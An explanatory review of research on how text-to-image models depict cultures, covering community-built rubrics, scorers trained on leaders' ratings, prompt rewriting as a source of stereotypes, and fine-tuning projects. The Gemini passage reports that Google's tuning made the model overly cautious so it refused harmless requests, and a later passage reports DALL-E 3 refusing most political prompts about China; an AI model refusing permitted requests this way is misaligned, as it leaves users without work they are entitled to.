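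- a guide cane and a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing notes by touch (United Kingdom)
- the mridangam, a drum used in South Indian classical music, and pallanguzhi, a board game (Tamil Nadu)
- the Kasavu saree, an off-white garment with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat (Kerala)

Groups of four or five people looked at 16 generated images of each Indian object and decided whether each image could represent the object in a tourism advertisement, needed improvement or was unusable. They then explained their decisions and discussed other varieties of the object. The blind participants took part separately, each with a sighted partner, and judged the images from spoken descriptions.

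The researchers sorted these comments into visible features and the reasons for wanting them. For each object, they kept roughly five to ten features that participants agreed were essential. Two reasons came up in all three communities: the object should be able to function, and nobody should mistake it for something better known. The mridangam needs a black circle on each drumhead, which shapes its tone, and leather straps along the body for tuning. A participant from Kerala said of the Kasavu saree, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

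For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o (2024) write its own rubrics. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but its mridangam rubric left out the black circles. Its criteria for a braille notetaker included a screen for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person.

Participants had some preferences unrelated to accuracy. Real braille notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, and the final rubric accepts both. But participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

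### How five image models did

The researchers generated ten images of each object with each of five models. The researcher who had led the workshops on each object checked its images against the rubric. An image counted as appropriate only if it met every criterion. The table gives the number of appropriate images out of ten.

| Object | GPT-Image-1 (2025) | DALL-E 3 (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | FLUX.1 dev (2024) |
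|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pallanguzhi | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mridangam | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kasavu saree | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-Image-1 produced 29 appropriate images out of 60, and the other four models together produced 15 out of 240. FLUX.1 dev produced none.

The difference is clearest in the drum images. All ten of GPT-Image-1's mridangams had the black circles, and none of the other 40 did. Those 40 also often had the wrong kind of wood or lacked the straps. GPT-Image-1 failed mainly by adding decorative patterns to the body, which should be plain.

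The models mostly got the saree's best-known features right. Of the 50 images, 86% had the right colour and border, and 88% avoided heavy embellishment. But only 38% seemed to show crisp cotton, and 24% clearly showed the pleats and drape. GPT-Image-1 was reliable on colour and material, and its failures were mostly in the drape.

The comparison is less fair because the prompts differed between models. GPT-Image-1 received only "a photo of" the object. In earlier trials, Stable Diffusion 3 had generated unrelated food and buildings from such prompts for the Indian objects, so the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion and FLUX models longer prompts written by DALL-E 3. The published example prompt for the saree describes it as "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", so a model that followed the prompt would hide the drape and fail. The example for the boat includes intricate carvings, although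 the rubric requires a plain bow.

The guide cane is a fairer test because a blind member of the research team wrote the longer description and nothing in it conflicts with the rubric. FLUX.1 dev still failed all ten times, while GPT-Image-1 succeeded nine times. GPT-Image-1's lead is therefore probably real, though for the Indian objects it may be smaller than the table shows.

Requiring an image to meet every criterion also makes the results look worse than a typical image might. The mridangam has nine criteria, so an image with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Only one of the 50 Chundan Vallam boats had the right stern, so that criterion alone disqualified almost every image.

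### When members of a community disagree

Participants disagreed about the acceptability of 33% of the images they saw. The share ranged from 13% for the Chundan Vallam to 63% for pallanguzhi. Johnson and colleagues took the majority's view of each image and left highly contested features out of the rubrics. For example, the rubric does not mention red tape on a guide cane, which often signals that the user is also deaf, because blind participants disagreed about it.

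Leaving out contested features makes a rubric easier to agree on, but the researchers acknowledge that it can favour the dominant view within a community. If one district of Kerala wore the saree differently from the rest, the rubric might not include its version.

The researchers report that the rubrics matched the majority's judgment for more than 80% of the workshop images. This is weak evidence, partly because the rubrics came from discussions of those same images. For the mridangam, the majority accepted only two of the 16 images and the rubric accepted none, which gives 88% agreement. Rejecting every image automatically would have given the same result. The saree is a better test because the majority accepted half of the images, and the rubric still matched the majority's judgment for 81% of the saree images.

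The written rubric also left out some of what participants meant. They accepted patterns woven into the gold border of the saree but disliked extra decoration on its body, and the rubric included only the requirement that the saree "must not contain heavy embellishments". A second researcher, who had not attended the workshops, took this to rule out any decoration and agreed with the workshop leader on only 58% of the images.

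A rubric can also reduce a tradition to one form. The rubric for a Kasavu saree requires cotton throughout and a border three to five inches wide. A silk saree would fail even if a weaver in Kerala had made it, and only four people took part in the workshop behind that rule. But a community's rubric can be more flexible than a model's. GPT-4o's rubric for pallanguzhi required seven pits in each row, while participants knew of boards with five to seven. The rubrics seem reasonable for testing whether a model can draw a common form of an object. They would be riskier as a training target, because rewarding only images that pass would teach the model to avoid legitimate variants.

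Another way to handle disagreement is to discuss it. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities to judge 199 generated stories about living with diabetes, illustrated by FLUX.1 Kontext pro (2025). Participants first scored the stories individually from 0 to 100. Each community then met for two hours to discuss the stories that had divided its members, and participants could keep or revise their views.

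Agreement on the individual scores (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.81 for the Hausa participants, between 0.60 and 0.63 for the Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa groups, and 0.33 for the Xichangana group from Mozambique. The lowest figure is misleading because this measure is low when the items differ little from one another, and the Xichangana participants gave nearly every story a low score, with an average of 24.5. They agreed that the stories were bad but not on which were worse.

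Some of their objections would be hard to write as criteria for judging an object. A Xichangana participant explained that wearing a hat to a hospital consultation is disrespectful, even if the hat itself is accurate. Other stories had no obvious mistakes but hardly any cultural detail. An AmaXhosa participant described one as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

### Training a scorer on one person's ratings

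A third approach gives one person the authority to speak for the group. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes scorers for three disability organisations. Two are in Kenya, for people with vision impairments and people of short stature, and one is in the United States, for people with dwarfism. The researchers built each scorer in four steps:

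1. A leader from the organisation works with its members to collect 400 photographs that show how they want to be seen, and writes a description of each.
2. Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 (both 2025) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (2024) each generate images from 100 of the descriptions.
3. The leader rates these images from 1 to 5, with a single overall score for each.
4. The researchers use the ratings to fine-tune Phi-4-multimodal (2025), a vision-language model, to predict the leader's score.

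They then tested the scorers on new images from simpler prompts, such as "A blind person cooking". The table compares three automatic scores with the leaders' ratings, using Kendall's τ. This is the number of image pairs that the score and the leaders rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. LLaVAScore is an existing measure of how well an image fits its prompt.

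| Organisation | Community scorer | LLaVAScore | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.50 means the scorer and the leader put 75% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.22 means 61%. Guessing would give 50%. The scorers did significantly better than the same model without the leaders' ratings, but their lead over LLaVAScore could be due to chance.

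The leaders' own consistency limits how well a scorer can do. The leader for vision impairment rated some of the images again six months later. The paper measures the agreement between the two rounds with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of images with a first rating of i and a second rating of j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The leader's agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.54, and the scorer's agreement with the leader on the new images was 0.24.

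In several published examples, the leader had become stricter after noticing details such as a misused cane. The researchers interpret this as better judgment rather than random variation. If they are right, the scorer still applies the leader's earlier standard and would need new ratings from time to time.

The leader for vision impairment had a stronger claim to speak for others than most participants in such studies. The organisation represents more than 3,000 learners, and the leader consulted over 50 people while collecting the photographs. But the researchers did not check whether other members would have rated the generated images similarly, and a member who disagrees with the leader has no direct influence on the scorer.

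The Kenyan leader's priorities also differed from those of the British participants. Under the British rubric, an image of a notetaker with invalid braille fails. The leader would rate an image highly if it respectfully showed a blind student using a device in an inclusive classroom, even if the model drew the device imperfectly. A scorer or rubric from one community is therefore a poor guide to what another community wants, even for the same kind of object.

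The researchers also used the scorers to filter images before users would see them. Without the leaders' ratings, the model let through 95% to 100% of the images the leaders considered bad. The trained scorers let through 20% to 50%, but they also removed between a tenth and a third of the good ones. The method has not been tried on garments, instruments or artistic traditions.

### Artists who question a fixed definition

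An artist may not want a model to reproduce the accepted form of a tradition. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024), three artists with ties to Iran and the Persian Gulf experimented for several weeks with tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. They discussed their work with a museum curator, an art historian and an architectural historian.

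The curator described how the West imagines Persian culture through certain objects from a particular period. The art historian described a culture of everyday life and resistance. One artist combined the two by generating carpets and ceramics with protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom". These images would probably have failed a rubric based on historical carpets because of the slogans the artist wanted.

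The slogans looked as if someone had woven them into the carpets, but the writing was gibberish. It reminded the curator of nineteenth-century Orientalist paintings in which the artists had filled carpets with "squiggle, squiggle, squiggle". Image models of the time garbled text in general, and newer ones render it more reliably, so this fault may be less common now. But a viewer who could not read the script might have missed the gibberish and rated the carpets as authentic.

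The group also disagreed about how to improve the models. One artist wanted an open library of images that anyone could add to and correct, like Wikipedia. Another artist and the art historian preferred archives that only certain people could use. The historian was uncomfortable with collecting more data just so AI could depict Iran better, and said that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets".

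## Prompt rewriting as a source of cultural bias apart from the dataset

Commercial image systems often rewrite a user's prompt before passing it to the image model. A stereotyped picture can therefore come from words the user never typed rather than from the image dataset.

The language model that rewrites a prompt may add objects, clothes, lighting and a setting. In an example from Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for developers who used DALL-E 3 (2023), the rewriting added a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier to the prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". According to the guide, the purposes of rewriting include safety and "more diverse and higher-quality images".

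Microsoft's customers could read the rewritten prompt but could not turn the rewriting off. According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting was on by default for Imagen 4 (2025), but developers on Google's cloud platform could turn it off. Google returned the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, which covers models up to GPT-Image-2 (2026), a chat model automatically revises the prompt, and developers can read the revised version. People who use these systems through an ordinary website usually see only the picture.

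### What the rewriters add for each place

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewritten text itself. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 everyday situations, such as "a living room", in areas that include housing, work, policing and holidays. Each situation has one English prompt that names no place, and one prompt for each of 31 pairings of a place with a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This gives 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Cameroon is the only sub-Saharan African place included, and Mexico the only Latin American one.

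The researchers collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 (2025) in April 2026. They had also planned to test xAI's system, but xAI stopped returning its rewritten prompts around March 2026.

One of the DALL-E 3 prompts was "an opposition politician in Australia". The rewriter placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House and added, "A koala is seen in the foreground on a eucalyptus tree."

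The first of the study's three measures is how heavily a rewriter marks a place. Linguists call a category marked if people point it out and unmarked if they take it for granted, as when someone says "male nurse" but just "nurse" for a woman. Urman and colleagues compared embeddings of the rewritten prompts:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewritten prompt with no place, rewritten prompt with a place)

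The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The researchers conclude that the rewriters treat the United States as the closest thing to a default.

Language could explain part of this, but not all of it. The American and British prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no place. GPT-Image-1.5 also left 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in other languages, which the researchers had to machine-translate before comparing them. But the prompts for Australia and one set for India were also in English, and both scored higher than Germany.

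The second measure, flattening, is high if a rewriter adds the same few words whatever the topic. Software lists the words that the rewriter added, removes place names, and looks for words that are common for one place and rare for the others. It then calculates two shares:

flattening = (share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive + share of prompts with a top-ten distinctive word) / 2

Suppose a rewriter adds 2,000 different words for a country, 360 of them distinctive, and 252 of the 280 prompts contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. The shares are 0.18 and 0.90, and the score is their average, 0.54. This is close to the highest score in the study, 0.55, which GPT-Image-1.5 received for Finland with prompts in Swedish. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages. For the Swiss and Nordic places, between 77% and 96% of the prompts contained at least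 one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

Flattening was therefore worst for wealthy European countries, which is hard to explain by a general preference for Western culture. Some Arabic-speaking places had heavily marked prompts but only moderate flattening.

For the third measure, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive words for each place and judged whether they were stereotypes. "Pyramid" came first for Egypt in all three systems. DALL-E 3's list for Mexico included "cactus", "mariachi" and "sombrero". The researchers did not score this step or ask people from each place to judge the words.

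The lists are more mixed than these examples suggest. GPT-Image-1.5's ten most distinctive words for Mexico include "talavera", a type of Mexican pottery, but not "sombrero" or "mariachi". Imagen 4's second word for Egypt was "koshary", an everyday dish of rice, lentils and pasta. Such words may reflect real knowledge of a place. Whether they amount to a stereotype depends on the scene, since cut-paper decorations, for example, suit a Mexican street party better than a police station. A few words, including "information" and "locate" on GPT-Image-1.5's list for China, are probably artifacts of the machine translation.

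### Drawing from the original and the rewritten prompt

Urman and colleagues used two open models that do not rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning (2024) and FLUX.2 dev (2025), to test whether the added words change the pictures. Each model generated pictures from the original English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and then from versions rewritten by GPT-5.4 nano (2026), which had served as the rewriter for GPT-Image-1.5. All other settings stayed the same. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL (2025), then described every picture. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contain a particular word.

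| Place and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: "Union", as in Union Jack | 11.7 | 40.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| United Kingdom: "decker", as in double-decker | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia: "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

The study's strongest result is that the rewritten text must have caused the difference between the two sets of pictures. The same image model generated both sets, so its own biases cannot explain the difference.

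India was a partial exception because some of the clichés came from the image models themselves, which drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. With SDXL, rewriting also removed a cliché, as the word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of Indian scenes generated from the original prompts and in none from the rewritten ones.

The study's broader scores are harder to interpret. With FLUX.2, rewriting moved the descriptions further from those for prompts that named no place, and the largest typical increase was for the United States. But the rewriter added few distinctive words for the United States, so part of the increase probably comes from extra detail of any kind. A third set of prompts, with the same amount of culturally neutral detail, would have isolated the effect of the cultural words. The flattening scores in this test also reach 1.29, although an average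 of two shares cannot exceed 1. The researchers may have added the shares without dividing by two. If so, the reported 52% rise for British pictures from FLUX.2 would still be correct.

The test also does not show how much the rewriter contributes in a commercial product, because it used SDXL and FLUX.2 in place of the commercial image models. Google's prompt-rewriting switch for Imagen 4 would have allowed a more direct comparison, at least on its cloud platform. In the three commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The image models may have supplied much of the rest.

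Because the four places in the main test are all English-speaking, Urman and colleagues added a smaller test on Switzerland. They compared pictures generated from German, French or Italian prompts, from English prompts with "in Switzerland" added, and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting again introduced cultural words, including "fondue" and "lederhosen". Lederhosen are better known as Bavarian and Austrian dress, so the rewriter may have filled in details from a more famous neighbour.

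### Where the rewriter's associations come from

A rewriting model has its own training data, which is mostly text. If web pages about Egypt mention pyramids far more often than offices, the model can learn that association from text alone. The study separates the rewriting step from the image model, but it does not separate bias in the rewriter's training data from the effect of its instructions. For example, a rewriter instructed to add vivid detail may add a landmark because landmarks are vivid.

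In many newer image models, the language model that processes the prompt also receives hidden instructions from the developer, and there is some evidence that these instructions contribute to bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that removing them made words linked to demographic bias significantly less common in the processed text. The study did not examine countries, but the same could apply to cultural stereotypes. Changing an instruction is also much cheaper than retraining an image model.

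### The language of the prompt

People who write prompts in different languages might also get different pictures of the same scene. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with recent systems in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, looking at the values a picture conveys rather than its clothes or buildings. A picture of a classroom, for example, can show pupils raising their hands to speak or a teacher leaning in to listen.

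The researchers had a language model turn existing questions about values into such scenes. They kept 2,773 and tested the image systems on 960 of them. The scenes cover six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised for comparing national cultures. One scale, power distance, runs from accepting unequal authority to treating people as equals. Three AI models looked for evidence of each value in the pictures, and a majority vote decided. The score for each scale is

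S = (pictures showing only A − pictures showing only B) / pictures showing A, B or both

where A and B are the two ends of the scale. S runs from −1 to 1.

When the prompt named no country, switching its language from English to Chinese typically changed a score by only 0.07. The switch did not reverse the direction of any of the 36 scores (six scales for each of six systems). For GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash (all 2026), switching to Hindi or Thai changed the scores by a similar amount.

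Naming a country had a larger effect. When English prompts set the scene in China instead of the United States, the average score for power distance rose by 0.31 and the average score for individualism fell by 0.22. Adding "United States" to an English prompt changed no average score by more than 0.06, so pictures from prompts that named no country already scored much like pictures from prompts that named the United States.

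The AI judges are a weak point. Five people checked 20 pictures, and the judges agreed with the majority view 80% of the time. They mostly erred by missing evidence that people had found. The scores also cover only values, so they don't measure whether a Hindi prompt produces more Indian clothing or food than an English one.

Prompt rewriting may help explain why the prompt's language mattered so little. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. If newer systems also translate prompts, the image model may receive much the same text for an English prompt and a Chinese one.

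Other studies disagree about the effect of language. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) describes image models that respond to a non-English prompt with cultural stereotypes, as if the language mattered more than the meaning. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts in various languages often produce pictures that are culturally neutral or lean towards English-speaking cultures. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so both patterns could be real.

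Shi and colleagues analysed two models and concluded that both had the cultural knowledge but did not activate it strongly enough. They made the pictures more consistent with the relevant culture by amplifying certain neurons, without retraining the main model. A bland picture therefore does not prove that the training data lacked better ones.

Lyu and colleagues also ran two open models with and without their prompt rewriters. The rewriter for HiDream-O1 (2026) moved its pictures towards a need for certainty by 0.54 on the scale, while the one for FLUX.2 dev moved its pictures away from it by 0.27. In one case, the prompt described someone who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. HiDream's rewriter changed this to a joyful person on a mountain summit and left out the family.

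### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people

An earlier case shows that adjustments after training can also work against an imbalance in the data. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained on Google's behalf that the company had tuned the feature, which ran on Imagen 2 (2023), to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. According to this explanation, the tuning failed to allow for requests where showing a range made no sense, including some historical ones, and the model also became too cautious and refused harmless requests.

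Raghavan does not explain what the tuning involved, so it may or may not have included rewriting prompts. But someone who saw only the pictures could have concluded that Google had trained Imagen 2 on an unusually diverse dataset.

DALL-E 3's rewriter produced similar variety in text. Given the prompt "a family", it described an East Asian mother and a white father with a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. But it placed them at a picnic in a park with sandwiches and lemonade, which is not a culturally neutral scene.

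Safety filters also affect which images users can get from a model. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the WORLDVIEW prompts about politics in China and 50% of those about Russia, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking places. A lack of generated pictures of Chinese politicians would in this case result from a company's rules, not a shortage of photographs.

### What earlier audits can still show

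Prompt rewriting largely doesn't affect the evidence linking image counts to Stable Diffusion's output, because the researchers ran the models themselves and knew which prompts they used. Results for commercial systems are less certain. Benchmarks such as *CuRe* and *CulturalFrames* compare open models with systems such as DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 (2024), whose images also depend on a rewriter. The uncertainty is greatest for underspecified prompts. If a system responds to "a house" with an image of an American suburb, the rewriter may have added that setting to the prompt.

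Rewriting can also hide a gap in the image data. A language model could add to the prompt that a mridangam has leather straps along its body, and the image model might then draw the drum fairly well even if its training data included few correctly captioned images of one. The system would do well on a benchmark even though its training images were poor.

An auditor can reduce the uncertainty by saving the rewritten prompt with each picture and, where the developer allows it, repeating the test with rewriting off. The test date also matters because companies replace these systems quickly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists May 12, 2026 as the date DALL-E 3 left its developer service, and Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists shutdowns of the Imagen models from August 2026. OpenAI set December 1 as the shutdown date for GPT-Image-1.5. The WORLDVIEW word lists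 therefore describe systems that companies have withdrawn or plan to withdraw, and the replacements may add different words.

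## Adding missing art and images to training data

Prompt rewriting does not fill the gaps in the image data. Several groups have tried to fill them by collecting pictures of a neglected culture and training an existing model on them. Their collections range from under a thousand pictures to about 200,000, and only some groups measured whether the pictures made a difference.

### How fine-tuning and weighting work

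Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training, by the same procedure, on a new and usually much smaller collection of images. Because the model can already draw faces, cloth and buildings, it needs far fewer pictures than one trained from scratch.

Small projects often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original network alone and learns a correction to it. A layer of the network is a large grid of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed, trains two narrow grids, B and A, and adds their product to W:

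new layer = W + BA

If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain about 164,000 numbers, a tenth as many. Training B and A therefore takes less memory than training W, and the smaller correction has less capacity to memorise the new pictures.

A developer who mixes new pictures with old ones can also weight them, so that the software picks them more often than their number would justify. With n images of a rare style, N other images and a weight of w for each rare image,

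share of the rare style in training = wn / (wn + N)

Suppose 1,000 of a million images, or 0.1%, are Persian miniatures. If each miniature has a sampling weight of 50 and every other image has a weight of 1, the miniatures' share rises to 50,000 / (50,000 + 999,000), or 4.8%. In a million draws, each miniature appears about 48 times, and most other images appear once or not at all. The model still has only 1,000 different miniatures to learn from, and the repetition gives it many more chances to memorise each one.

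Such weights can get very large. Wang and colleagues raised seven rare languages to 1% each, which made each Hindi example come up about four times as often as before and each Maori example about 1,000 times as often. Hindi had started at 0.267% and Maori at 0.001%.

### Four projects

*SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small collection, the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), and a training method to go with it. *CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a far larger set of images of Russian culture, collected for Kandinsky 3.1 (2024), a model from the Russian company Sber. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes workshops in which artists and others trained their own versions of a model. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026) describes a plan for a small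 art generator that would draw on a museum's textiles and calligraphy.

| | CCUB | CRAFT | Beyond Bias | Museum textiles and calligraphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 924, from six countries | About 200,000 | No count published | None obtained so far |
| Who chose them | People with at least five years' experience of living in the country | Annotators with written rules | Workshop participants | The Victoria and Albert Museum, if it agrees |
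| Who captioned them | The same people | Annotators, with a second group checking | Not described | Not described |
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) | Kandinsky 3.1 (2024) | Flux (version not given) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) |
| Training | LoRA, separately for each country | Fine-tuning on 416 processors | LoRA | Heavy weighting of the museum's images |
| Test | Rankings by 51 people | Comparisons by 12 people | Participants' impressions | None |

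Each CCUB contributor supplied 20 to 30 pictures, either their own photographs or links they found through Google. The pictures cover nine categories, such as food, clothing and festivals, and include both modern and traditional scenes. Art is a small part of the collection, with 107 images across dance, music and visual arts, or about 18 per country.

For CRAFT, the team listed about 8,000 people, objects and works that Russians would recognise, from samovars to characters in Soviet cartoons. They searched the web for each one in Russian and filtered the results by hand, because a model trained on the unfiltered pictures did badly. Their filtering rules allowed pictures with elements of other post-Soviet cultures, which could teach the model to present Georgian or Uzbek things as Russian.

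The CRAFT team also tested whether software could write the captions. LLaVA-NeXT (2024), a vision-language model, described Yuri Pimenov's painting *New Moscow* at length without naming the painter or the title, while the human caption gave both. People took an average of 5.23 minutes to correct an automatic caption and 4.52 minutes to write a new one, so the team used only human captions. At that rate, 200,000 captions would take one person about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, which helps explain why most developers let models write captions.

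Software then translated the captions into English, which caused new errors. It often translated the Russian word for "cosmonaut" as "astronaut", which Vasilev and colleagues blame for pictures of cosmonauts with American flags.

### How much the new pictures helped

The CCUB test is the most informative of the four. People from China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria ranked sets of four generated pictures of their own country from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) by how well the pictures represented its culture. Unmodified Stable Diffusion had an average rank of 3.07, a version fine-tuned on CCUB with a safeguard against memorisation had 2.56, and the full method had 1.84.

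Well over half of the improvement therefore came from changes in the training method, with the same pictures. The most distinctive change uses the original model's mistakes. For each CCUB photograph, the original model draws its own version with the same layout, so that the two differ mainly in cultural detail. Training then pulls the new model's picture towards the photograph and away from the old model's version, by reducing

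loss = max(distance to photograph − λ × distance to old version + m, 0)

where λ and m are settings. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, a picture at a distance of 0.6 from the photograph and 0.3 from the old version has a loss of 0.5. Once those distances are 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is zero, and this part of the training stops pushing.

The rankings show which pictures people preferred, not how accurate the pictures were. The fine-tuned models also tended to generate more modern scenes, which may have made their pictures seem less stereotypical even where the traditional details had not improved.

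CRAFT's result is harder to interpret. Twelve people compared pictures generated from 120 prompts about Russian culture. They preferred the fine-tuned Kandinsky 3.1 to Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL (all 2023) and the Russian model YaART (2024), and rated it about as highly as DALL-E 3 (2023). But these models differ in many ways besides the pictures added in fine-tuning. The comparison didn't include Kandinsky 3.1 before fine-tuning, and the only evidence of what fine-tuning changed is a handful of sample pictures.

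Vasilev and colleagues also copied the whole dataset 50 times to help subjects with few examples. If the model trained only on this dataset, the copying left every subject's share unchanged. A cartoon character with five pictures still had a tenth as many as one with 50. Giving more weight to the rare subjects alone would have changed the shares, and they list better balancing as future work. Rare subjects remained one of the model's main weaknesses.

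Beyond Bias describes nine workshops run by Gooey.AI, which makes AI tools, and the Goethe-Institut in India. More than 200 participants generated pictures over 1,600 times. When they asked existing models for Mughal miniatures, they got symmetrical palaces and generic royal courts. With their own fine-tuned models, they made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. One participant trained a model on her own embroidery. Prasad and colleagues say that pictures from the fine-tuned models reflected local culture better, but they didn't measure accuracy, and nobody outside the project has tested the claim. One of them, Singh, works for Gooey.AI. Participants chose which pictures to use, and at a London workshop they could also decide whether to release their datasets for training future models.

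The museum project may never happen. Marks and colleagues had contacted the museum about a donation, but the computer scientist helping them could not continue. They wanted to weight the museum's images so heavily that arabesques and calligraphic forms would override the model's usual patterns. They aimed to build a small generator that uses little energy and produces surprising pictures, so even a finished version would not have tested whether a model can learn Islamic calligraphy correctly.

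Researchers who combine several new collections also need to know which one helped. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which covers an Arabic AI system, describes training a separate model on each dataset with the same basic settings, so any difference between the models comes mostly from the pictures and their captions.

### What fine-tuning can damage

A model trained many times on a few pictures may memorise them. Stable Diffusion trained for 3,000 steps on each country's images in CCUB, one image per step, so it processed each picture roughly 20 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, prompting it with a caption from the collection, such as one about women in hanboks walking down a street, produced near copies of the original photograph.

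To make the model copy its training pictures less, Liu and colleagues had another model write a plainer caption for each picture. They then penalised the network if its predictions for the detailed caption strayed too far from those for the plain one. The similarity between generated pictures and training pictures fell from 0.591 to 0.550 on one measure, and the variety among pictures generated from unseen captions rose from 0.317 to 0.379. The generated pictures still stayed fairly close to the training pictures.

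Fine-tuning on one culture can also make a model worse at other things. After the full CCUB training, the distance between generated pictures and ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset rose by about 10%. The CLIP score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.813 to 0.799. This drop may be misleading, because CLIP has cultural gaps of its own and people thought the fine-tuned pictures matched better.

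The choice of training algorithm also affects the risk. In more than 60 training runs for *Fanar 2.0*, the model often learned the new pictures faster with Lion than with the more common AdamW, but the results varied more and were sometimes inconsistent.

Researchers can also change a model's output without adding images to its training data. Shi and colleagues improved cultural scores by amplifying certain neurons, with almost no change in how well the images matched the prompt or how varied they were. Their method can only bring out knowledge that the model already has.

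### Correcting a picture after the model has drawn it

Software can also supply missing knowledge at the moment of use, without training the model at all. Thai, Khong and Le (2026), in *SAVIER*, did this for Vietnamese subjects such as the ao dai, a long tunic worn over trousers, and the brick towers of the Cham people. Their system has five steps:

1. An earlier tool, Culture-TRIP, expands the user's prompt with descriptions it has looked up, and an image model draws a first picture.
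2. A second model, which reads text and images, lists what the user asked for. Separately, it lists features that identify the subject, each with a word-for-word quotation from Wikipedia.
3. The same model describes the first picture without seeing the prompt, so the prompt cannot influence what it reports.
4. It compares the lists with the description and writes up to three corrections.
5. The image model draws the picture again from the corrected prompt, with one or two reference photographs as a guide.

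For each of 50 prompts, a person checked a list of two to four features that the picture should show. Another AI model then classified each feature as present, partly present or absent. The table gives the percentage of features present, counting partly present ones as half.

| Method | Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | FLUX.1 dev (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Expanded prompt | 55.6 | 59.1 |
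| Expanded prompt and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full system with corrections | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The photographs account for most of the gain over the expanded prompt. The differences between the last two rows are small enough to be chance, so the elaborate checking added little by this measure. But with FLUX.1 dev, the checking made the pictures look somewhat more Vietnamese overall, according to a separate automatic score.

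Expanding the prompt with text alone gave FLUX.1 dev's pictures more of the right features, but also made them look more Chinese overall, China being Vietnam's better-known neighbour. On a five-point scale, the score for looking Chinese rose from 2.54 to 3.08, while the score for looking Vietnamese stayed at 2.50.

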